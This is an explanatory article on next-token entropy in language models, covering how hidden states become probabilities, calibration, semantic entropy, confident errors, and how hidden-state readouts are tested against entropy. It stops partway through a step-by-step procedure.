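# Next-token entropy as a measure of model uncertainty, and its relation to late-layer commitment

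## How a language model turns hidden states into a next-token distribution

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before producing each token, the model computes the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Almost all of the probability may fall on one token, as after "The capital of France is", or it may be spread over hundreds. Next-token entropy summarizes this spread in a single number, and researchers commonly use it to measure the model's uncertainty about the next token.

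A language model produces the next-token distribution only at the end of a long calculation. During that calculation, the model stores a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token in the text, and every layer revises it. Some researchers have tried to estimate the distribution's entropy from these hidden states. Others have looked for the layer after which the model's leading candidate no longer changes. Both lines of work depend on the details of the calculation, which this section describes from start to finish.

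### From a token to the last hidden state

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks in which each position in the text can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, uses the toy example "refund order please". If each word is one token, the model predicts the token after "please" from the third position.

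The model first looks up each input token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "please", for example, becomes that token's starting vector. The model's designers choose *d*, which is called the hidden dimension. It is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and 2,560 in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model.

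The vector then passes through the layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 32 in Pythia-2.8B. Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other positions: it computes a weight for the current position and every earlier one, then takes a weighted mix of vectors derived from them. In the toy example the last position gives about 44% of its weight to "order", 31% to "refund" and 25% to itself. The feed-forward block (also called an MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what was there before. Each adds its output to the existing vector, so that after layer ℓ

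h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Unrolling this sum shows that the vector after any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it this way. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and the hidden state after a layer is its value at that point. Because the stream has the same *d* dimensions at every layer, one can compare the hidden states after layers 20 and 21, or measure the angle between the states of neighbouring tokens. One can also apply the model's last decoding step to an intermediate layer, although the result may not be meaningful.

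In modern designs, each block works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream, while the stream itself stays unscaled (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The stream vector can therefore grow very long. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, link this arrangement to very large values that build up across the layers and to a tendency for deeper layers to contribute less.

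Not all models use a single running sum. DeepSeek's V4 models (2026) replace it with several parallel streams, and each layer takes in a learned combination of them and distributes its output back across them. Most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out. Much of the research on confidence relies on GPT-2, Pythia and the Llama models, which all have a single stream.

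### From the last hidden state to probabilities

After the last layer, three operations turn the hidden state into a distribution. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, here with a general symbol for the normalisation:

p = softmax(W_U Norm(h)).

Here h is the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, a vector of *d* numbers. Norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax produces probabilities. The result p has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The formula is evaluated from right to left, starting with h.

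Norm is usually either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's components from each component and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²). Both then multiply each component by a learned factor, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned offset as well. Both remove the overall length of the vector. Under RMSNorm, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the learned factors apply.

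Zhang and Sennrich (2019), who proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that this indifference to scale was what made LayerNorm work and that the subtraction was dispensable. Their version cut running time by 7% to 64% across the models they tried, with comparable results, and it has since become the usual choice. For present purposes the two are close to interchangeable. Before the learned factors, each puts the vector on a sphere of radius √d, so only its direction can affect the prediction. (A tiny constant in the denominator, there to prevent division by zero, makes this very slightly inexact.)

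The unembedding matrix has one row of *d* numbers for each vocabulary token. To compute a token's score, or logit, the model multiplies each number in that token's row by the corresponding number in the normalised hidden state and adds the results. A token gets a high logit when its row points in a similar direction to the hidden state, and rows with larger entries can produce larger logits. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this step turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits.

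Hydari and Iqbal use a simplified example with two dimensions and four candidate tokens, each representing an action a customer-support system might take next, and omit the normalisation. The hidden state is (1.0, 0.5). The row for "look up the order" is (2.0, 1.0), so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The same calculation, with a small constant added for one of the tokens, gives 1.35 for "escalate the case", 1.0 for "ask for clarification" and −1.0 for "deny the request".

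Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For the four tokens, the exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 19.13, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. These depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four logits would not change them. "Look up the order" has a logit 1.15 higher than "escalate the case", so it is *e* to the power 1.15, or about 3.2, times as probable. A single logit doesn't determine a probability by itself, since a logit of 2.5 gives 64% here but would give almost zero if another token had a logit of 9.

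A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next position. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the calculation up to the probabilities is deterministic under controlled conditions, and that any deliberate randomness enters with the draw. Entropy is a property of the distribution, so it has a definite value even if the decoder never draws a token.

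A language model forms each next-token prediction through successive layers at one position, and it generates text by repeating this process from one position to the next. When researchers write that a model "commits" to an answer, they may mean that it does so across layers or across tokens.

### Temperature

Users can adjust the distribution before the draw by dividing all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature. A value below 1 widens the gaps between logits and sharpens the distribution, and a value above 1 narrows them and flattens it. For the four-token example, Hydari and Iqbal give these probabilities:

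| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The tokens have the same order in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking, but the entropy does change. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) includes a proposition that lowering the temperature always lowers the entropy, except in degenerate cases such as when all the logits are equal. A greedy decoder would choose the same token at all three temperatures, but that token's probability would range from 45% to 87%.

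A model's confidence in its favoured token can therefore change while the token stays the same. Changing the temperature setting does this, and so does anything inside the network that scales all the logits together. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons in the last layer that do roughly this through the final normalisation.

### How training shapes the distribution

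The formula for p would work just as well with random weights, and the probabilities would then mean nothing. They acquire a meaning from the training objective, the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a training text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and records minus its logarithm:

loss = −Σₜ log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

Training adjusts the model's weights, including those of the unembedding matrix, to reduce the sum of the penalties for its next-token predictions. Each penalty is near zero when the model gives the actual next token a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

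Suppose that a context continues with token A in 70% of cases and with token B in the other 30%. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). Assigning 0.5 to each gives a loss of 0.69. Assigning 0.99 to A and 0.01 to B gives a much higher loss of 1.39, because the loss is so large in the 30% of cases where B appears. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the general result that minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the data distribution and the model's.

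Training penalises a model for being more or less confident than the text warrants, which is the main reason to treat the spread of the distribution as a sign of uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training should therefore produce fairly well-calibrated models, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. They also warn that, on their measure, a model that spread its probability evenly over every possible string would be perfectly calibrated despite having learned nothing about language.

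Moreover, the loss rewards matching the training text, whether or not that text is true. In *Position*, a critique of reasoning tests, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake. A model trained on such books may continue "Question: … Answer:" with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training. A low-entropy distribution therefore puts most of its probability on a few continuations that may or may not be correct.

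### Base models and instruct models

A model that has gone through only this first stage, pretraining, is a base model, which continues text. Developers turn it into an instruct model, an assistant that answers questions, through further stages known together as post-training. Chan and colleagues describe the usual steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of requests and good responses, with special markers showing where each begins. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it counts only the response tokens. Preference tuning then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse, and widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives them. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses, for example for reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem.

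These later steps change what the probabilities represent. Instruction tuning still fits the model to a distribution of text, though a much narrower one. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning do not, and nothing in them directly trains the model so that outcomes given a probability of 0.7 occur seven times in ten. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy, but neither predicts nor rules it out for the others.

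According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training makes them less so even when it raises their accuracy. Post-training also tends to narrow the distribution. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) compared base and instruct models on tasks such as mathematics, coding and story writing. The branching factor, which is roughly the number of continuations still open at each step, was lower after instruction tuning in all 12 comparisons. The narrowing affects content as well as wording. The instruct model in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) concentrated on fewer topics than its base model did when given open prompts such as "Think of a food", and this held in every domain.

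The same entropy can mean different things in base and instruct models. A sharp distribution in a base model suggests that similar contexts in the training text had few continuations, while in an instruct model it may reflect a style that post-training rewarded. Results about the hidden states of GPT-2 XL or Pythia-2.8B, which are both base models, need to be tested again before anyone applies them to a chat assistant.

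### Entropy and the layer at which a prediction settles

The last hidden state determines p and therefore its entropy, so anyone who runs the model to the end can compute the entropy exactly. Even so, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, measured how sharply the path of hidden states bends over the last few tokens, partway through the network, and tested how well that angle predicts the entropy of the output. Why do researchers use hidden-state measurements to predict entropy rather than, for example, whether the model's answer is correct, and how much does a successful prediction tell them?

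In the eight models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the token that finally ranks highest already leads at about 20% of positions in the earliest layers, and at about 35% by the end of the first phase of processing (roughly the first fifth of the layers). At the other positions it takes the lead later, sometimes very late. The layer at which a token takes the lead need not determine its final margin, because the gaps between logits can grow or shrink while their order stays the same, as the temperature example shows. A prediction that settles only in the last few layers is therefore not necessarily one the model has low confidence in.

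## What next-token entropy measures and what it misses

The entropy of a next-token distribution is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Claude Shannon introduced this measure in 1948. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, which King and colleagues use, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. The smallest GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its maximum entropy is 15.6 bits. The customer-support example in the previous section has an entropy of 1.39 bits at temperature 1, 0.69 bits at temperature 0.5 and 1.79 bits at temperature 2.

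### Surprisal and the effective number of choices

The surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, with the model's own probabilities as the weights. In the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the first token has a surprisal of 0.515 bits and each of the others 3.322 bits, so

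H = 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits.

Next-token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token if that token is drawn from the model's distribution. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer, or even the actual next token.

Raising 2 to the power H (or *e*, if H is in nats) turns entropy into an effective number of choices. Eight equally likely tokens have 3 bits of entropy, which gives 2³ = 8 effective choices. The distribution above has four possible tokens but only 2.6 effective choices. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes this number, averaged over a text, as roughly how many plausible words could come next.

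The many improbable tokens in a large vocabulary add up, so the number is not a literal count. Suppose a model gives one token 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 50,000 tokens. The entropy is 2.03 bits, slightly more than for four equally likely tokens. In practice, entropy still tracks the number of likely tokens fairly well. Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, decoded a distribution after each layer of four Llama and Gemma models and counted how many tokens it took to cover 60% of the probability. Layer-to-layer changes in entropy and in that count had rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.88.

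Calculating entropy exactly requires the whole next-token distribution. Some commercial services return log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, so users have to treat all remaining tokens as a single "other" token. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) warns that entropy computed this way is probably a slight underestimate.

### Top probability, margin and Rényi entropy

Two simpler measures are the probability of the top token and the margin between the top two. Neither depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, so they can rank two predictions differently from entropy. For example, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a higher top probability and a wider margin than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which makes it look more certain. But it also has higher entropy, at 1.36 bits against 1 bit, because its probability is spread over four tokens instead of two.

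The Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon's, show where the disagreement comes from. For an order α above 0 and different from 1,

H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α.

Rényi entropy approaches Shannon entropy as its order α approaches 1. Lower orders give more weight to improbable tokens, and higher orders give more weight to the most probable ones. As α goes to infinity, it becomes min-entropy, which is the negative log of the top token's probability.

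| Measure | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Margin between top two | 0.60 | 0 |
| Max-entropy (α → 0) | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Shannon entropy (α → 1) | 1.36 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Collision entropy (α = 2) | 0.94 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Min-entropy (α → ∞) | 0.51 bits | 1.00 bit |

The ranking reverses somewhere between orders 1 and 2. Both rankings are valid, because the top token's probability is what matters to someone who will take only that token, while the alternatives also matter to someone who will sample. Max-entropy is useless for a language model because softmax gives every token some probability, so the result is always the log of the vocabulary size. Ali and colleagues got equivalent results over a range of orders that included Shannon's, and kept Shannon entropy because it has no parameter to tune.

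### When entropy matches the loss

Entropy is the surprisal to expect if the model's probabilities are right. The log loss, the training penalty described earlier, is the surprisal of the tokens that actually come. If the probabilities match the frequencies in the text, the two averages must be equal. The gap between them is therefore a test of calibration:

gap = average entropy − average log loss.

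A negative gap means overconfidence, because the actual tokens surprise the model more than its own distribution implies. A positive gap means underconfidence. The earlier example, in which token A follows a context 70% of the time and token B 30%, shows both cases (in nats):

| Probability given to A | Entropy | Average log loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | +0.04 |
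| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.39 | −1.33 |

The first row is a warning. A model that gives A and B equal probability is miscalibrated, yet its gap is zero. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, explain why, for predictions with two possible outcomes. If the model gives an outcome probability p and its true frequency is p*, then under log loss their formula becomes

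loss − entropy = (p* − p) × ln((1 − p) / p).

The second factor is zero at p = 0.5, so the loss there is the same whatever the outcome. Errors can also cancel in an average, for example when a model is overconfident about code and underconfident about prose.

Their main theorem gives a stricter condition for trusting entropy. A loss predictor, a separate function trained to estimate the model's loss on each input, can do clearly better than entropy only if the model is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the predictor can pick out. The converse also holds, apart from blind spots like p = 0.5. In their experiments with ordinary classifiers, loss predictors beat entropy by more when this miscalibration was worse.

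Entropy is a fair measure of uncertainty about the next token when the model is calibrated on the kind of text in question, not just on average across all text. A base model processing text like its training data comes closest to meeting this condition.

### Entropy calibration in generated text

The condition is harder to meet when a model continues its own text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia) with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of human-written texts and let it write up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were Wikipedia passages, stories written for online prompts and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples of each. For the stories, the model also received the prompt. They then subtracted the average log loss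 on the human text from the average entropy per step in the model's text.

The gap was positive and grew as the text got longer. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising. Braverman and colleagues had found the same drift in earlier models. For GPT-2, the effective number of choices was 23.7 when they estimated it on real text and 61.2 in long generations.

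The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. In training, the context is always human text, but during generation an odd token becomes part of the context and makes the next one more likely to be odd. Cao and colleagues print samples from Qwen2.5-14B that show the result. Passages with an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token read well, but those at about 5 nats or more are incoherent. Passages below 1 nat are repetitive or copied from the training data, so very low entropy can be a sign of memorisation.

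Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. The calibration error scaled roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times larger has about 11% less error on prose and 50% less on code.

A simplified model in the same paper could explain the difference. It assumes that generation goes off course whenever the language model emits an item it saw only once in training. If the item at frequency rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r^s, the chance of emitting such an item falls as m^(1/s − 1), where m is the number of training examples. In prose, s is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps, because there are always new rare items. In the code dataset, s is 1.5, which predicts an exponent of −0.33. The fit is good, but it rests on three datasets, and the researchers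 call for tests on more datasets before anyone relies on it.

Users can bring the entropy down by lowering the temperature, but this raises the log loss, because it takes probability away from less common continuations that people do write. Instruction tuning usually had the same two effects. Is the trade-off unavoidable? Cao and colleagues prove that it isn't, under one assumption. Their procedure changes each candidate token's probability to

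new p ∝ p^(1 + w) × exp(−w × F),

where F is a prediction of how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose that token. With a positive weight w, the formula penalises tokens that lead into high-entropy text, even if they look likely now. The procedure starts at the last position and works backwards, choosing each w to minimise the log loss and then fitting the predictors of F that the position before it needs.

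The theorem states that if some algorithm can learn to predict F with an average error of at most δ on new text, then the adjusted model's log loss is no higher than the original's, and the total gap over T tokens is at most 2Tδ plus a term for imperfect optimisation. The method would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, each trained on many sampled continuations, so nobody could run it in practice. The theorem still shows that a model can in principle have calibrated entropy without losing variety.

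The source of the text matters when entropy is used in research on hidden states. When a researcher records a model's entropy at each position in human-written text, the model's own errors never enter the context, so the drift doesn't arise. Entropy recorded during long generations includes the drift.

### Variety in text and lack of knowledge

Even perfectly calibrated entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variety in the text itself and remains however much the model is trained. Better training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so any spread in the distribution reflects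 missing knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so even a model that knew everything about the lake would have high entropy there.

Entropy alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Sweden" and "Finland" has 1 bit of entropy, and so does a model that splits it evenly between "a" and "the". The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) draws the same conclusion about per-token entropy in general. Separating the two kinds requires further information, such as how much several independently trained models disagree, but training several large models is expensive.

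Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They counted a small model's uncertainty as epistemic on tokens where it had high entropy and the large model had almost none, and they trained probes on the small model's hidden states to predict these cases. In a comparison of LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, these tokens tended to be dates, names and technical terms. The labels are imperfect because the large model also has gaps in its knowledge, and the method counts uncertainty from any gap the two models share as aleatoric.

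Even if a measurement of hidden states predicts entropy well, it may be tracking how many ways the sentence could continue at that point, which has little to do with what the model knows.

### Different wordings of the same answer

Entropy also treats every pair of different tokens as a disagreement. A model about to write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" may split its probability between "France's" and "Paris" at the first token, and the entropy will be about 1 bit although the answer is not in doubt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use this example to motivate semantic entropy, which is an entropy over meanings. They compute it in three steps:

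1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, as judged by a smaller language model trained to recognise implication.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Semantic entropy is −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), where c is a group of answers with the same meaning and x is the question. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy over these three answers is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 0.33 nats.

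*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and chat or instruct models, with ten sampled answers to each question. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy based on the probabilities of whole token sequences. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank answers. To turn entropy-based scores into probabilities of error, Jenane, Walha and colleagues had to fit a further curve to answers already marked right or wrong (*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, 2026).

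The method depends heavily on how answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues report that it once treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date, and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that such failures are common. The implication model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." When they replaced the usual comparison models with one trained to judge whether two answers state the same fact, the best average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

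Semantic entropy doesn't show whether a model knows the answer either. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as aleatoric uncertainty over meanings, since it describes the spread of answers from one fixed model. Estimating it also requires repeated sampling, while next-token entropy can be calculated from a single forward pass.

### One token and a whole answer

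Next-token entropy measures uncertainty at a single step. A model asked for the capital of Australia may begin with "The" almost every time, so the entropy at that step is very low, even if the model is uncertain between "Canberra" and "Sydney" five tokens later.

The entropy of a whole answer is the entropy of the first step plus the expected total entropy of the later steps. Suppose that an answer starts with "Yes" or "It" with equal probability, that nothing follows "Yes", and that four equally likely endings follow "It". The first token has 1 bit of entropy, and the whole answer has 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 bits. Adding up the entropies along one sampled answer gives 1 bit if it starts with "Yes" and 3 bits if it starts with "It". *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) states the general point that the uncertainty of the generation process is a property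 of the full tree of possible outputs. For real models, this tree is too large to compute, so researchers estimate its entropy from samples.

Averaging entropy over the tokens of one long answer takes less compute but can mislead, because most of the tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of small models on hard science problems, reports that mean token entropy over a chain of reasoning failed as a signal for this reason. The token that states the answer was no more help on its own, since the margin there was almost always very wide. We would expect a wide margin if the model had committed to an answer earlier in its reasoning (across tokens, not layers), but the experiment does not show when this happened.

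### Wrong answers with low entropy

*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) splits answers at the median entropy and finds that 14.95% of all answers were both low-entropy and wrong, so roughly three in ten low-entropy answers were wrong. The share of all answers that were both low-entropy and wrong depended heavily on difficulty. It was 2.96% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 31.47% on AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students.

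Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. *HACK* (2025) looks at questions that a model answers wrongly in one setting even though tests show it has the relevant knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

Confident errors are much more common in models after post-training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. Each base model gave between 38 and 104 such answers, while each instruct model gave between 560 and 2,061.

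Sampling more answers helps detect errors only if the errors vary between samples. When Huang and colleagues asked the instruct models the same questions again, the models repeated the same false answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. They report an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in instruct models. The instruct figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found, also in instruction-tuned models. Part of the explanation may be that Huang and colleagues mainly resampled confident errors, while Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method does not suit errors a model makes consistently.

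Two other results support this reading. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy has an AUROC of just 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because models repeat the misconceptions with confidence. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with a reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two independently sampled wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, so agreement between samples was weaker evidence that an answer was right.

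Code makes the problem easy to see because tests can establish whether a program works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) evaluated 17 uncertainty measures, including entropy and top probability, on programs written by four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best measure for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no single measure was best throughout. In one example, the task required comparing every pair of elements in a list. The model gave about the same average probability to the tokens of a correct program and to those of a faulty one that compared only neighbouring elements.

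## Why internal readouts are tested against entropy

Low entropy does not guarantee a right answer, as the confident errors in the previous section show, but researchers who study hidden states still often try to predict entropy. They build a readout, a function that estimates a quantity from hidden states, and check how closely its output follows the model's next-token entropy. Entropy is a convenient target, but the last hidden state already determines it, so some successful predictions mean very little.

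### Reasons for choosing entropy

Anyone with an open model's weights can compute its next-token entropy exactly at every position of any text, without an answer key. A thousand tokens of ordinary prose give a thousand entropy values, even though the text may contain nothing that can be marked right or wrong. These values carry less information than a thousand independent measurements because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Measuring correctness requires reference answers and a rule for comparing them with the model's. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that studies use different rules, such as exact match or equivalence of meaning, and that researchers then compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

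Entropy is a single number, which suits a readout that also produces one. Its formula sums over all tokens, so it doesn't depend on which tokens have which probabilities. An angle between hidden states doesn't identify tokens either, so it could plausibly track how spread out a prediction is, though not which tokens the model favours. Entropy does depend on how the vocabulary splits text into tokens, which makes per-token values hard to compare between model families. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting losses per byte of text.

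The theoretical reason is that training shapes the next-token distribution directly. A measurement that follows entropy may therefore show how the network organises its hidden states to meet the training objective, which is what King and colleagues wanted to find out. For a fully calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues derive what the average entropy contains:

average entropy = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q).

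Here X is the context, Y is the next token, and q is the model's prediction. The first term is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, measured as the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 checkpoints from four model families, log loss fell by less than 0.34%, so the calibration condition nearly held. The second term can still be large, because a model that ignored context and always predicted each token's overall frequency would also be calibrated.

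### The determinism objection

The main objection follows from the formula p = softmax(W_U Norm(h)). Once the model has computed the last hidden state h, only fixed arithmetic remains, so the entropy is a function of h. Written with the logits zᵢ, and in nats, it is

H = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ.

In the customer-support example, the two terms are 2.95 and 1.99, so the entropy is 0.96 nats, or 1.39 bits. A readout that recovers this number from all of h has only learned to reproduce the model's last step. Ahdritz and colleagues likewise call it trivial to predict a model's entropy from its final state.

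Liang and colleagues state the objection in a general form. They list four observable things, each of which determines the next: the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the hidden state, the token distribution, and the distribution over meanings. Any quantity computable from the token distribution is therefore also computable from the hidden state, but the reverse is not true because every step discards information. For example, the final normalisation discards the length of the hidden state, which no function of the token distribution can recover.

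Moving to an earlier layer only partly answers the objection. After layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, the hidden state at one position does not determine the output, because attention in later layers brings in information from earlier positions. The states at all positions together do determine it, because they are the only input to the remaining 28 layers. The information is therefore present from the start, and the question is how hard it is to extract. Liang and colleagues distinguish the information in an observation from the part that a given kind of estimator can use. On this view, a successful prediction is informative when the readout is too simple to carry out the remaining computation.

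### What makes a test informative

The linear probe, a common and simple readout, is a weighted sum of the components of a hidden state plus a constant. In GPT-2 XL it has 1,601 adjustable numbers. A regression on one geometric measurement, such as an angle, has only two (a slope and an intercept) and cannot reconstruct the output calculation. If such a regression predicts entropy at a middle layer, one simple property of the hidden states varies with entropy well before the model has finished computing its prediction.

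Any readout with many parameters can fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers score it on data that was not used to fit it. Splitting the tokens at random may not be enough, because tokens from the same passage can fall in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in chains of reasoning by assigning whole questions to one side of the split, so that no probe is scored on a chain it was trained on.

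A readout can also succeed by recognising the current token. For instance, models often have high entropy after a full stop, and a hidden state carries a lot of information about the token at its position. King and colleagues therefore ran further analyses that control for each token's overall frequency. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict later tokens and compares them with a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

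None of these controls shows that the model uses the measured property. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes linear probes as tests of whether hidden states represent some information, whether or not the model's prediction depends on it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers must change a hidden state and run the rest of the network. King and colleagues add a vector at a middle layer, with a length equal to 20% of the distance to the next token's state, and recompute the curvature and the entropy. Since almost any added vector may change the entropy, they compare vectors along the path of hidden states with vectors in unrelated directions.

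### A readout test step by step

The procedure that King and colleagues used for curvature works for any single measurement:

1. Run the model on a set of texts. At each position, store the hidden state after every layer and the entropy of the next-token distribution. King and colleagues leave out the first six positions, where the model has little context.
2. Choose a layer and compute the measurement from its hidden states, which gives one number per token.
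3. Divide the data into ten parts. On nine of them, use least squares to fit the line: entropy ≈ a + b × measurement.
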